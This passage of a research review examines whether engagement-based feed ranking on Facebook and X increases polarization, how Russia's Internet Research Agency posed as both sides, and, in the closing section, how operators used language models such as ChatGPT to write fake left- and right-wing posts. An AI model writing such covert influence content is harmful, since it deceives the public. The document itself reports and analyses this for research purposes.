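| No reshares | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political news fell by more than half; content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 percent | No significant change |
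| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 percent of content, against 53.7 percent in the usual feed | No measurable change |

Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) gives the approximate sample sizes, and *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the figures on reshares.

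The chronological feed made people spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's staff had seen the same drop whenever they turned ranking off, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Removing reshares left participants knowing less about the news, because most reshared news came from trustworthy sources.

Nyhan and colleagues' results are the most precise. They measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization and how extreme people's views were, and seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations. However, it replaced like-minded posts more with posts from sources with no clear leaning, which rose from 25.6 to 35.9 percent of what people saw,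 than with posts from the other side, which rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent. Participants also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw.

These are good reasons to doubt that small changes to a person's feed quickly change their politics. They don't rule out effects from years of earlier use, and the researchers point out that removing like-minded posts might reduce polarization less than adding them would increase it. However, later experiments that reordered posts by content, including Stray and colleagues', did find small reductions in affective polarization.

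### The dispute over emergency measures

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned whether these experiments had tested Facebook's usual feed. They pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes reduced misinformation in the feeds of people who kept Facebook's algorithm, so readers of the chronological-feed paper might wrongly conclude that the algorithm normally shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

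According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues warned from the start that three months might be too short, that the results might not apply outside the United States, and that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds used the algorithm. They also assigned feeds at random, so their comparison is valid for the two feeds that people actually had in late 2020.

The criticism is strongest for the finding about untrustworthy content, because the emergency measures made the algorithm look better on that point. It is weaker for the finding about attitudes, and Bagchi and colleagues did not show that polarization would have changed without the measures. But if the measures also made the usual feed less divisive, there was less polarization for a chronological feed to remove.

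### Publishers and parties responded to the reward

The experiments also could not measure the effect that Peretti and the European parties had complained about. About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month in late 2020, and Nyhan and colleagues altered the feeds of roughly one in 20,000 of them. No party would rewrite its posts for so few readers. People in the altered and unaltered groups saw different selections of posts, but publishers and politicians wrote them all under the same system of rewards. If the 2018 change caused harm by encouraging people to write more hostile posts, both groups would have been exposed to that harm, and comparing them would not reveal it.

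Facebook's ranking system only had to predict comments and shares. It did not have to learn that hostility increases engagement over the long run, whereas the simulated recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study learned to exploit changes in its users. Social media managers could discover that hostility worked by posting, checking the numbers and posting more of what did well. Facebook would have wanted the comments whether or not anyone's opinions changed, so any division was a by-product of its ranking, although from 2018 Facebook's managers had warnings from their own staff. Parties that attacked opponents to reach more people did use hostility as a means, but they made that choice themselves.

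Divisive posts can become more prominent even if nobody writes new ones. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2018 change as giving more weight to active engagement and personalizing the feed more. They built a small news site where participants chose an article from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, much like liking or sharing a post. Each click added to an article's popularity, and a highlight could add far more. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so the articles they preferred rose in the list, where more moderate people on the same side saw and clicked on them too.

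In one version of the model, a click adds 1 point and a highlight adds another 100. If extreme users highlight a fifth of the articles they click on and moderates highlight a tenth, an extreme user's click is worth 21 points on average and a moderate's is worth 11. The extreme user therefore has almost twice as much influence over the list.

D'Ignazi and colleagues compared strongly personalized, engagement-based ranking with neutral ranking in an experiment with human participants. Under the engagement-based ranking, people read more extreme articles, and left-wing and right-wing readers moved further apart in what they read. This supports an explanation for why divisive material spreads. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed, so their findings don't contradict the null results on attitudes from 2020.

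### Meta's ranking of political posts since then

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Meta kept reducing political content until January 2025, when its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would bring it back. If a user followed a person or page, Facebook would treat political posts from that account more like other posts, and rank them using signals such as what the user likes and views.

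According to Meta's public statements, political posts in 2026 again go through a personalized ranking based partly on engagement. The 2018 points do not describe that ranking, because Facebook revised them repeatedly and Meta does not publish its current weights.

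## Field experiments on engagement ranking at X and other platforms

Outsiders can test a feed without the company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. The extension records the posts the platform sends, or reorders them before they appear on screen. Researchers have done this mostly on X, called Twitter until July 2023.

Field experiments on engagement ranking have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how many divisive posts people see, how much they dislike their political opponents, and how extreme their own opinions are. Twitter's engagement ranking clearly showed people more divisive posts. Changing how many hostile posts people see has a small effect on how much they dislike their opponents. There is little evidence that ranking makes opinions more extreme. When an experiment did find that X's feed changed people's political opinions, those opinions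 moved toward one side.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the person, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

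The table gives the differences in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| How partisan the political tweets were | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
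| Reader's feelings about the other side after the tweet | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side after the tweet | +0.08 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranking amplified partisan and hostile tweets for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, and both groups felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets it selected. Each rating records a reaction to a single tweet, and Milli and colleagues caution that the reaction may not last. But comparing the ranking with the chronological feed may understate how much the ranking changes what people see over the years. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and users may have learned to write tweets that it ranks highly, so the ranking also partly shapes the chronological feed.

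The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had rated. It was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers' feelings about their opponents were not significantly better. People apparently disliked hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side, so a platform that gave users what they asked for would still have shown them plenty of attacks on their opponents.

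Participants could answer only "yes," "indifferent" or "no" when asked if they wanted a tweet, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. A ranking system that only predicts what users will share could therefore fill their feeds with such posts, even if dividing people is not its goal.

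D'Ignazi and colleagues studied engagement ranking on their test news site, where likes and shares could push an article up the list. They first had 432 people choose articles from randomly ordered lists. People with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else. Another 1,534 people then used lists that were reordered according to what earlier readers did. Some lists were the same for everyone and counted only clicks, while others were separate for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers and gave heavy weight to likes and shares.

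On the separate lists, both left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20 percent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15 to 20 percent less often on centrist ones. For right-wing readers, the average position of extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2 in a list of ten. The experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes and shares together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the researchers' simulations, personalization did more than the reward to divide the two audiences.

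### Hostile posts and dislike of opponents

The best evidence that a feed's content affects dislike of political opponents comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign and changed how many hostile posts these users saw.

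A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. These posts made up 10.6 percent of participants' feeds at the start. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving hostile posts far down people's feeds or adding more of them from other participants' feeds. Each treatment had its own control group with unaltered feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team removed no posts because of concerns about censorship.

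The figures below come from the 2024 preprint and compare each group with its controls.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterward, on a 100-point scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
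| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Posts liked, controls → treated | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |
| Posts reshared, controls → treated | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |

The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the effect on warmth could be tiny or as large as four points. Pushing the feed in opposite directions moved people's feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which supports the finding. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in warmth were still present in the survey after the experiment, but the changes in anger had faded.

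An earlier test had found an effect in the same direction. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) showed 1,380 people a prepared feed of political posts. Moving antidemocratic posts down the feed lowered hostility to the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with an engagement-based feed. They got the same result with another 558 people when a language model rated the posts.

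Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on likes, reshares or time spent, and concluded that any effect on engagement was probably small. But the rate of liking fell by about a sixth in feeds with fewer hostile posts, and the rate of resharing doubled in feeds with more of them. A company would want a larger experiment before treating those differences as chance.

They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, which weakens the case that platforms profit from division. Based on those figures, a system optimizing for engagement would favor political posts, but not hostile ones over moderate ones. This seems to conflict with what Rathje and colleagues found, but X had already selected the posts in these feeds for engagement. Dull moderate posts would rarely have been included, which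 may have hidden a general advantage for hostile posts.

### Opinions on X moved toward one side

These experiments on hostile posts did not test whether people's views on policy became more extreme. Germain Gauthier and colleagues examined political opinions directly in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative on subjects such as policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers attribute this difference partly to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

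Dislike of the other party did not change significantly in either group. Stray and colleagues summarize the experiment as having mixed effects on engagement and opinions and no effect on affective polarization.

This result is evidence against X's ranking having optimized for division, since a system doing that would push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a rightward shift only among people who already leaned right would also have widened the gap between the two camps. But the result looks more like ordinary persuasion, whether or not anyone at X intended it.

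Like Facebook's 2018 formula, X's ranking could favor one side without containing any political criteria. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in the fall of 2024. They used a language model to score posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence of thought. They then looked at which posts the algorithm was more likely to promote from the accounts each user followed.

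The accounts people followed mostly expressed values close to their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but the Democrats in the sample tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Code that X published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post expected to draw a reply from one reader in 50 scores as high as a post that 54 percent of readers are expected to like. The popular posts on X mostly expressed values held by Republicans,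 so Democrats had more posts to argue with, and each reply could lead X to show them more posts like those.

The explanation is plausible but has little direct support so far. The researchers could analyze only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and replies are a small share of all engagement. They also say the explanation still needs an experimental test. If they are right, any resulting division is a by-product of rewarding replies, not user tampering.

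### How X ranks posts now

According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and lingering for at least two minutes.

In January 2026, X published code for a newer system, in which a model based on Grok, the chatbot on X, predicts from a user's recent activity how likely they are to like, reply to, repost or otherwise respond to each post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, and actions such as blocking or reporting count against a post. X did not release the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reply still counts for far more than a like.

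The formula scores only the response to the current post, so it does not directly reward making people more partisan, although repeated retraining could still favor long-term influence.

### Why other experiments found little change

Researchers have also made large changes to what people see and found almost no effect on attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Naijia Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy opinions. The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in polarization either.

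Duration explains part of the difference. People used the imitation YouTube only briefly, and a few videos are unlikely to undo political views held for years. But the Facebook experiments ran for three months and found no effect, whereas Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week. Sample size doesn't explain this, because Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment could have detected smaller effects than later experiments found.

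The difference in what the researchers changed probably matters more. The Facebook studies changed the order of posts or the sources they came from, which altered many things at once. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. They argue that broader changes have more diffuse effects and so are more likely to give mixed results.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Feelings about the other party seem to change after a week of seeing more hostile or less hostile posts, while policy opinions usually take more than that to change. X's algorithmic feed did shift opinions over seven weeks, but it pushed consistently in one direction and changed whom people followed.

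Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political posts, and the average participant's feed contained 32 percent. Someone who uses Facebook mainly for family photos has far fewer hostile posts to remove, so an effect among political users of X may not carry over to users of other platforms.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Researchers had submitted ideas for rankings that might reduce polarization, and the organizers tested three of these and two of their own. Each participant got one of the five or the platforms' usual ranking.

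| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value |
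| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings |

The five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, though this result alone narrowly missed statistical significance. If the estimate is accurate, the change would undo about two and a half years of the rise in American polarization. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change significantly.

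Only two of the five rankings had a significant effect individually. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced the polarization index by 0.042 standard deviations, and "Add News" reduced it by 0.044. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but they were small enough to be due to chance.

These effects are modest for half a year, but the experiment may understate what a platform could do. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where the average participant spent about three minutes a day on X and five or six on Facebook. Most participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The results also call for caution because only 3,739 participants completed the last survey, although dropout rates were similar across the rankings.

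X may have contributed much of the effect. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the estimated reduction fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. But the smaller sample made the estimate less precise, and including people who used X only a little brought it back to 0.027.

### What reducing polarization cost in engagement

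If a platform loses many users or much of their time whenever it reduces hostility, division is closely tied to its reward. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the best test of this so far. Stray and colleagues report that people spent on average 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These averages nearly match the results for the two reordering rankings alone, so the figures for each ranking are a better guide.

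| Ranking | Polarization index (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

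An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5 percent level.

Moving hostile posts down and constructive ones up increased time on X by about 16 percent but reduced time on Facebook by about 7 percent. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17 percent without clearly reducing polarization. These figures give no sign that a given reduction in polarization comes with a fixed loss of engagement.

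For the two rankings that significantly reduced polarization, Stray and colleagues estimate that total time on the three platforms fell by 0.06 and 0.03 minutes a day, neither distinguishable from zero. Adding up their estimates for each platform gives larger losses, 0.11 minutes for the reordering and 0.23 for the added news. Even the larger of these is about 2 percent of the time people spent on the platforms. Neither ranking significantly changed the total number of likes, comments and similar actions.

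People who got Add News or Challenging Stereotypes reported slightly worse experiences on social media, possibly because both added posts from accounts they did not follow. The ranking that moved toxic posts down caused no significant decline in reported experience.

However, Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, which showed that toxic content does increase engagement. A system that learned only from such a result could learn to keep toxic posts. But the X results suggest that some other ways of raising engagement also reduce hostility. At least on desktop, X could have gotten people to spend more time on the platform, even with the posts its ranking had already chosen.

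So a system can get its reward without dividing people, and on X division may not be the best way to get it. This weakens the case that any capable engagement-seeking system would end up dividing people. A system could still settle on division if it found that strategy first, or if its designers never tried the alternatives.

In the experiment, the extension could usually reorder only about 50 posts at a time, all of which the platform had already picked for engagement. A platform that chose constructive posts from its whole supply, and stopped using predicted engagement at that stage too, might lose much more of its users' time.

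The other possibility, central to Russell's argument, is that more partisan users bring in more clicks later. Polarization fell too little to test this. Participants began with a gap of about 40 points between the parties. If a tenth of their eight and a half minutes a day depended on that gap, narrowing it by 1.5 points would reduce their time by about two seconds a day, but the margin of error on total time was roughly 17 seconds in either direction.

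## Russia's Internet Research Agency and its work on both sides

Employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, had orders to divide people, whereas nobody set that goal for the ranking systems at Facebook and X. From 2014, the employees posed online as left-wing and right-wing Americans. This is probably the best-documented two-sided influence operation.

Much of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's bipartisan October 2019 report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Two outside teams analyzed the platforms' data for the committee, one led by Phil Howard of the University of Oxford and John Kelly of the analysis firm Graphika, and the other by Renée DiResta of the cybersecurity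 company New Knowledge. An indictment is only an accusation, but leaked documents and former employees describe the agency similarly.

### Quotas, statistics and orders

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to President Putin, funded the agency. It was part of a wider project that also aimed work at Russians and at other countries, and the whole project's monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million by September 2016. The agency's American department had more than 80 employees by July 2016, doing work that some recent operations give to language models.

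Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, said that in one shift she had to write five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. According to documents leaked in 2014, each blogger was to run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts, tweet 50 times a day and gain 500 subscribers within a month. Managers penalized people who missed their quotas.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the agency tracked likes, comments, reposts and changes in audience size, and reviewed posts to make sure they looked American. None of this measured whether Americans had moved further apart. The aim of dividing them came from the agency's instructions, which told staff to create "political intensity" by supporting radical groups and dissatisfied users. These instructions are better evidence of intent than the posts are, because employees who cared only about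 their numbers might have posted divisive material anyway, as publishers did after Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

Facebook told senators that its own software had sometimes recommended the agency's content to people who followed similar pages.

### Opposing rallies in Houston

On May 21, 2016, two groups of protesters, both invited by the agency, confronted each other outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. The agency's Facebook page Heart of Texas, which eventually had more than 250,000 followers, advertised a noon protest called "Stop Islamization of Texas." Its page United Muslims of America, with more than 325,000 followers, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same time and place. Neither page's advertisements mentioned the other event.

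The Senate Intelligence Committee reports that the protesters verbally attacked each other while local news crews covered the scene live. The agency ran everything from St. Petersburg and spent about $200 on advertising and promotion. Kelly compared the tactic to arming both sides in a civil war.

The agency also organized opposing rallies in New York on November 12, 2016, four days after the presidential election, one supporting Donald Trump and the other called "Trump is NOT my President." Facebook identified at least 130 events that the agency's pages had promoted. About 62,500 users said they would attend one, although that does not show that they went.

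The Houston protests are the clearest sign that the agency wanted conflict. An operator trying to win Texans over to either view would have had no reason to call out its opponents too. The agency may have run both pages to gain more followers, but that wouldn't explain why it sent both sets of followers to the same address at noon.

### Accounts for and against the police

On Instagram, the agency ran @pray4police, which had 127,853 followers, and @cop_block_us, which had 109,648. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University sorted 1,311 of the agency's Twitter accounts by what they posted between June 2015 and December 2017. They found that 617 posed as right-wing Americans and sent 663,740 tweets, while about 230 posed as left-wing Americans and sent 405,549. Most of the others imitated local news outlets, played word games or spread a hoax about poisoned turkeys.

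Kelly found that accounts on both sides had been registered and run from the same computer. Linvill saw the staff switch between left-wing and right-wing accounts from one hour to the next.

When football players knelt during the national anthem to protest racism and police brutality, the agency's left-wing accounts defended them and its right-wing accounts attacked them. In March 2018 @wokeluisa, supposedly a Black political science student in New York, drew 37,000 retweets by supporting the protests. @BarbaraForTrump was posting against them at the same time.

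The right-wing accounts mostly mocked Republicans as too moderate and rarely argued for conservative positions on taxes, regulation or abortion. The left-wing accounts mocked moderate Democrats. This fits an attempt to polarize Americans better than an attempt to promote either side's policies.

However, the agency divided its effort unevenly. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency targeted no group more than African Americans. Of its YouTube videos, 1,063, or about 96 percent, dealt with race and police brutality.

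### Posts for and against vaccines

*Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018) compared how often automated accounts, Russian trolls and ordinary users tweeted about vaccines between July 2014 and September 2017. It also analyzed the content of tweets with #VaccinateUS, a hashtag linked to the Russian accounts.

The Russian accounts posted about vaccines at a higher rate than ordinary users. According to a later review, *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, these accounts posted equal numbers of messages for and against vaccination. "Content polluters," accounts that may have been created mainly for marketing, shared antivaccine messages at a higher rate than ordinary users.

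Relias Media reprinted one supposedly pro-vaccine post: "You can't fix stupidity. Let them die from measles, and I'm for #vaccination!" Its insult suggests that the writer wasn't trying to persuade hesitant parents. Anti-vaccine posts suggested that elites were getting clean vaccines. David Broniatowski, quoted in Inverse, said this theme was unusual among real opponents of vaccines and might be an attempt to tie vaccination to class divisions.

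Broniatowski and colleagues concluded that the Russian accounts were promoting discord. They inferred this motive from the posts, and staff could also have chosen a heated topic to attract followers. But posting about vaccines was not an obvious way to help either presidential candidate, so support for one candidate explains these posts less well than it explains the agency's election material.

Arguing both sides can help the side with much weaker evidence. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, another review, notes that the seemingly balanced posts implied that the arguments for and against vaccination were equally good. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about vaccines.

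### Division and a preferred candidate

The agency's left-wing and right-wing accounts both attacked Hillary Clinton, and the left-wing ones backed her Democratic rival Bernie Sanders or the Green Party's Jill Stein. This suggests the agency wanted more than division, since it could have sown division by having its left-wing accounts support Clinton while its right-wing accounts supported Trump. An outline that circulated inside the agency in February 2016 included an instruction to criticize "Hillary and the rest (except Sanders and Trump)." That September, a reviewer criticized an employee who ran an anti-immigration page for posting too little criticism of Clinton.

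Even the agency's apparent support for Clinton was hostile. In July 2016 it promoted a rally in Washington called "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims." It recruited an American to hold a sign with a quote attributed to Clinton that called Sharia law "a powerful new direction of freedom."

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agency sought to help Trump and harm Clinton on the Kremlin's orders, and that most of the agency's content aimed to sow division. Only about 6 percent of its tweets, 7 percent of its Facebook posts and 18 percent of its Instagram posts named either candidate. The committee warned against reading too much into such counts, because the accounts posted much harmless material to seem genuine.

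The agency's behavior after the election is better evidence that it wanted more than a Trump victory. Its activity rose by 238 percent on Instagram, 59 percent on Facebook and 52 percent on Twitter, and it began stirring up anger at Trump on the left. The agency therefore promoted division while it supported Trump, and it kept promoting division after he won.

The Russian state probably used division to weaken a rival rather than as an end in itself. One former employee said the task was "to set Americans against their own government" and provoke unrest. Eugene Rumer, a witness before the committee, listed political disruption and distraction from strategic goals among the benefits to the Kremlin. This was a strategy that people chose and ordered, rather than behavior that a system learned.

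### Reasons to post to both sides

One reason to post to both sides is to build an audience. People follow accounts that seem to share their views, so an operator who wants to reach both camps needs accounts in both. Howard and Kelly describe how the agency's pages first appealed to a group's pride in its heritage or veterans, for example, and later posted material meant to outrage the followers they had gained. The page Army of Jesus, with more than 216,000 followers, posted religious encouragement almost every day. On November 1, 2016, it claimed that Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious posts. A commercial publisher might also run one magazine for conservatives and another for liberals, so posting to both sides does not prove that an operator wants them to fight.

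An operator who favors one candidate may also post to the other candidate's supporters to keep them from voting. Suppose Clinton leads by 5,100 votes to 4,900 in some county. Trump's supporters could put him ahead by converting 101 of her voters or by persuading 201 to stay home. The second approach requires about twice as many people, but each is easier to persuade because they don't have to like Trump. The message has to come from someone those voters trust, which is why an operator who favors the right might run left-wing accounts. In October 2016 the agency's Instagram account Woke Blacks told its followers they would be better off not voting at all. Young Mie Kim, a University of Wisconsin researcher who studied the agency's advertisements, found no comparable effort to discourage right-wing voters.

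Finally, an operator can post as one side to anger the other. The sign about Sharia law would have appealed to few Clinton supporters, but it could confirm her opponents' worst suspicions. The post wishing measles on the unvaccinated could do the same for people who distrust vaccines. This tactic works only if opponents see the material, whereas audience building and discouraging voters work best when each account addresses only its own side.

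These motives can overlap in a single account. Blacktivist, which drew 11.2 million likes, comments and other reactions on Facebook, built an audience around Black culture and anger at police brutality. Days before the election, the agency paid to promote a post on the Blacktivist Instagram account that urged people to vote for Stein.

### Effects on the people who saw the posts

Two studies linked surveys of Twitter users to data on the agency's accounts, and neither found that the accounts had changed people's politics much. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats for about a month in late 2017 and found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts substantially affected any of six political attitudes and behaviors. Christopher Bail had also run the 2018 experiment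 on which Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated users.

The users most likely to interact with the accounts were very interested in politics, used Twitter more than once a day and had contacts who mostly shared their views. Bail suggested to PsyPost (2019) that the accounts may have had little effect because they mostly reached people who were already polarized. He also noted that the study could not show whether the accounts affected the 2016 election. By late 2017 Twitter had removed many of them.

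For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the presidential election, then asked afterward how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts by the agency.

One percent of the participants accounted for 70 percent of all potential views of the agency's posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. The agency wrote for both sides, but on Twitter it mostly reached Republicans. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of its posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's timeline contained about 4 of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from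 politicians.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. They found no meaningful link between people having the agency's posts in their timelines and changes in their political ideology, voting or opinions on eight issues. People with more of these posts also did not come to see Trump and Clinton as further apart. The estimated links averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for opinions and 0.06 for the perceived distance between the candidates.

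These results make a large effect on Twitter users unlikely, but a small one remains possible. For 17 of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out links stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had far smaller effects, and this study could have missed effects of that size. The perceived distance between two candidates also differs from voters' dislike of each other, which the Houston rallies seemed designed to increase.

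Nobody assigned the agency's posts to people at random, so neither study can firmly establish cause and effect. Eady and colleagues also could not tell which posts people had seen. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted, and in the tone of their tweets, after the agency's bots contacted them, but that evidence is also correlational.

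Both studies covered only Twitter, where the agency posted most but got the least response. The Senate Intelligence Committee gives these figures:

| Platform | Agency's posts | Likes, comments, shares and other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | about 116,000 | 187 million |
| Facebook | about 61,500 | 76.5 million |
| Twitter | nearly 8.5 million, more than half in Russian | 72 million |

The agency put much of its effort on Instagram and Facebook into reaching Black Americans, so results from a Twitter audience dominated by strong Republicans may not apply to those platforms.

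Surveys of individual users would also miss harm from public reaction to the campaign. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to distrust their elections.

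## Fake accounts run with language models that argue both sides

The Internet Research Agency paid people to write as left-wing and right-wing Americans. Since 2024, several operators of fake accounts have used language models to write for both sides. The companies that run these models can read the operators' requests, which are the best evidence of whether a person decided to argue both sides. Social media platforms usually see only the finished posts.

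In each clearly documented case, a person chose which sides to argue and the model wrote the text. No published report shows a model taking up the opposing side on its own.

### An Iranian operation in 2024 and the Breakout Scale

OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes an early example. That August, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that had written articles for five websites posing as progressive and conservative news outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to write comments for one Instagram account and a dozen X accounts, some posing as progressives and others as conservatives. One X account posted #DumpTrump and another posted #DumpKamala. Most of the operation's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments.

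OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution measure of how far an influence operation has spread.

| Category | What investigators find |
|---|---|
| One | The material stays within one community on one platform |
| Two | It appears on several platforms, but real people don't pick it up |
| Three | It appears on several platforms, with some signs of reaching real audiences |
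| Four | Mainstream media carry it |
| Five | Celebrities amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence |

The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind or came to dislike the other side more. An operation can reach Category Four because a newspaper printed one of its articles, even if the article persuaded nobody. A low rating is more informative, because posts that almost nobody sees cannot divide many people.

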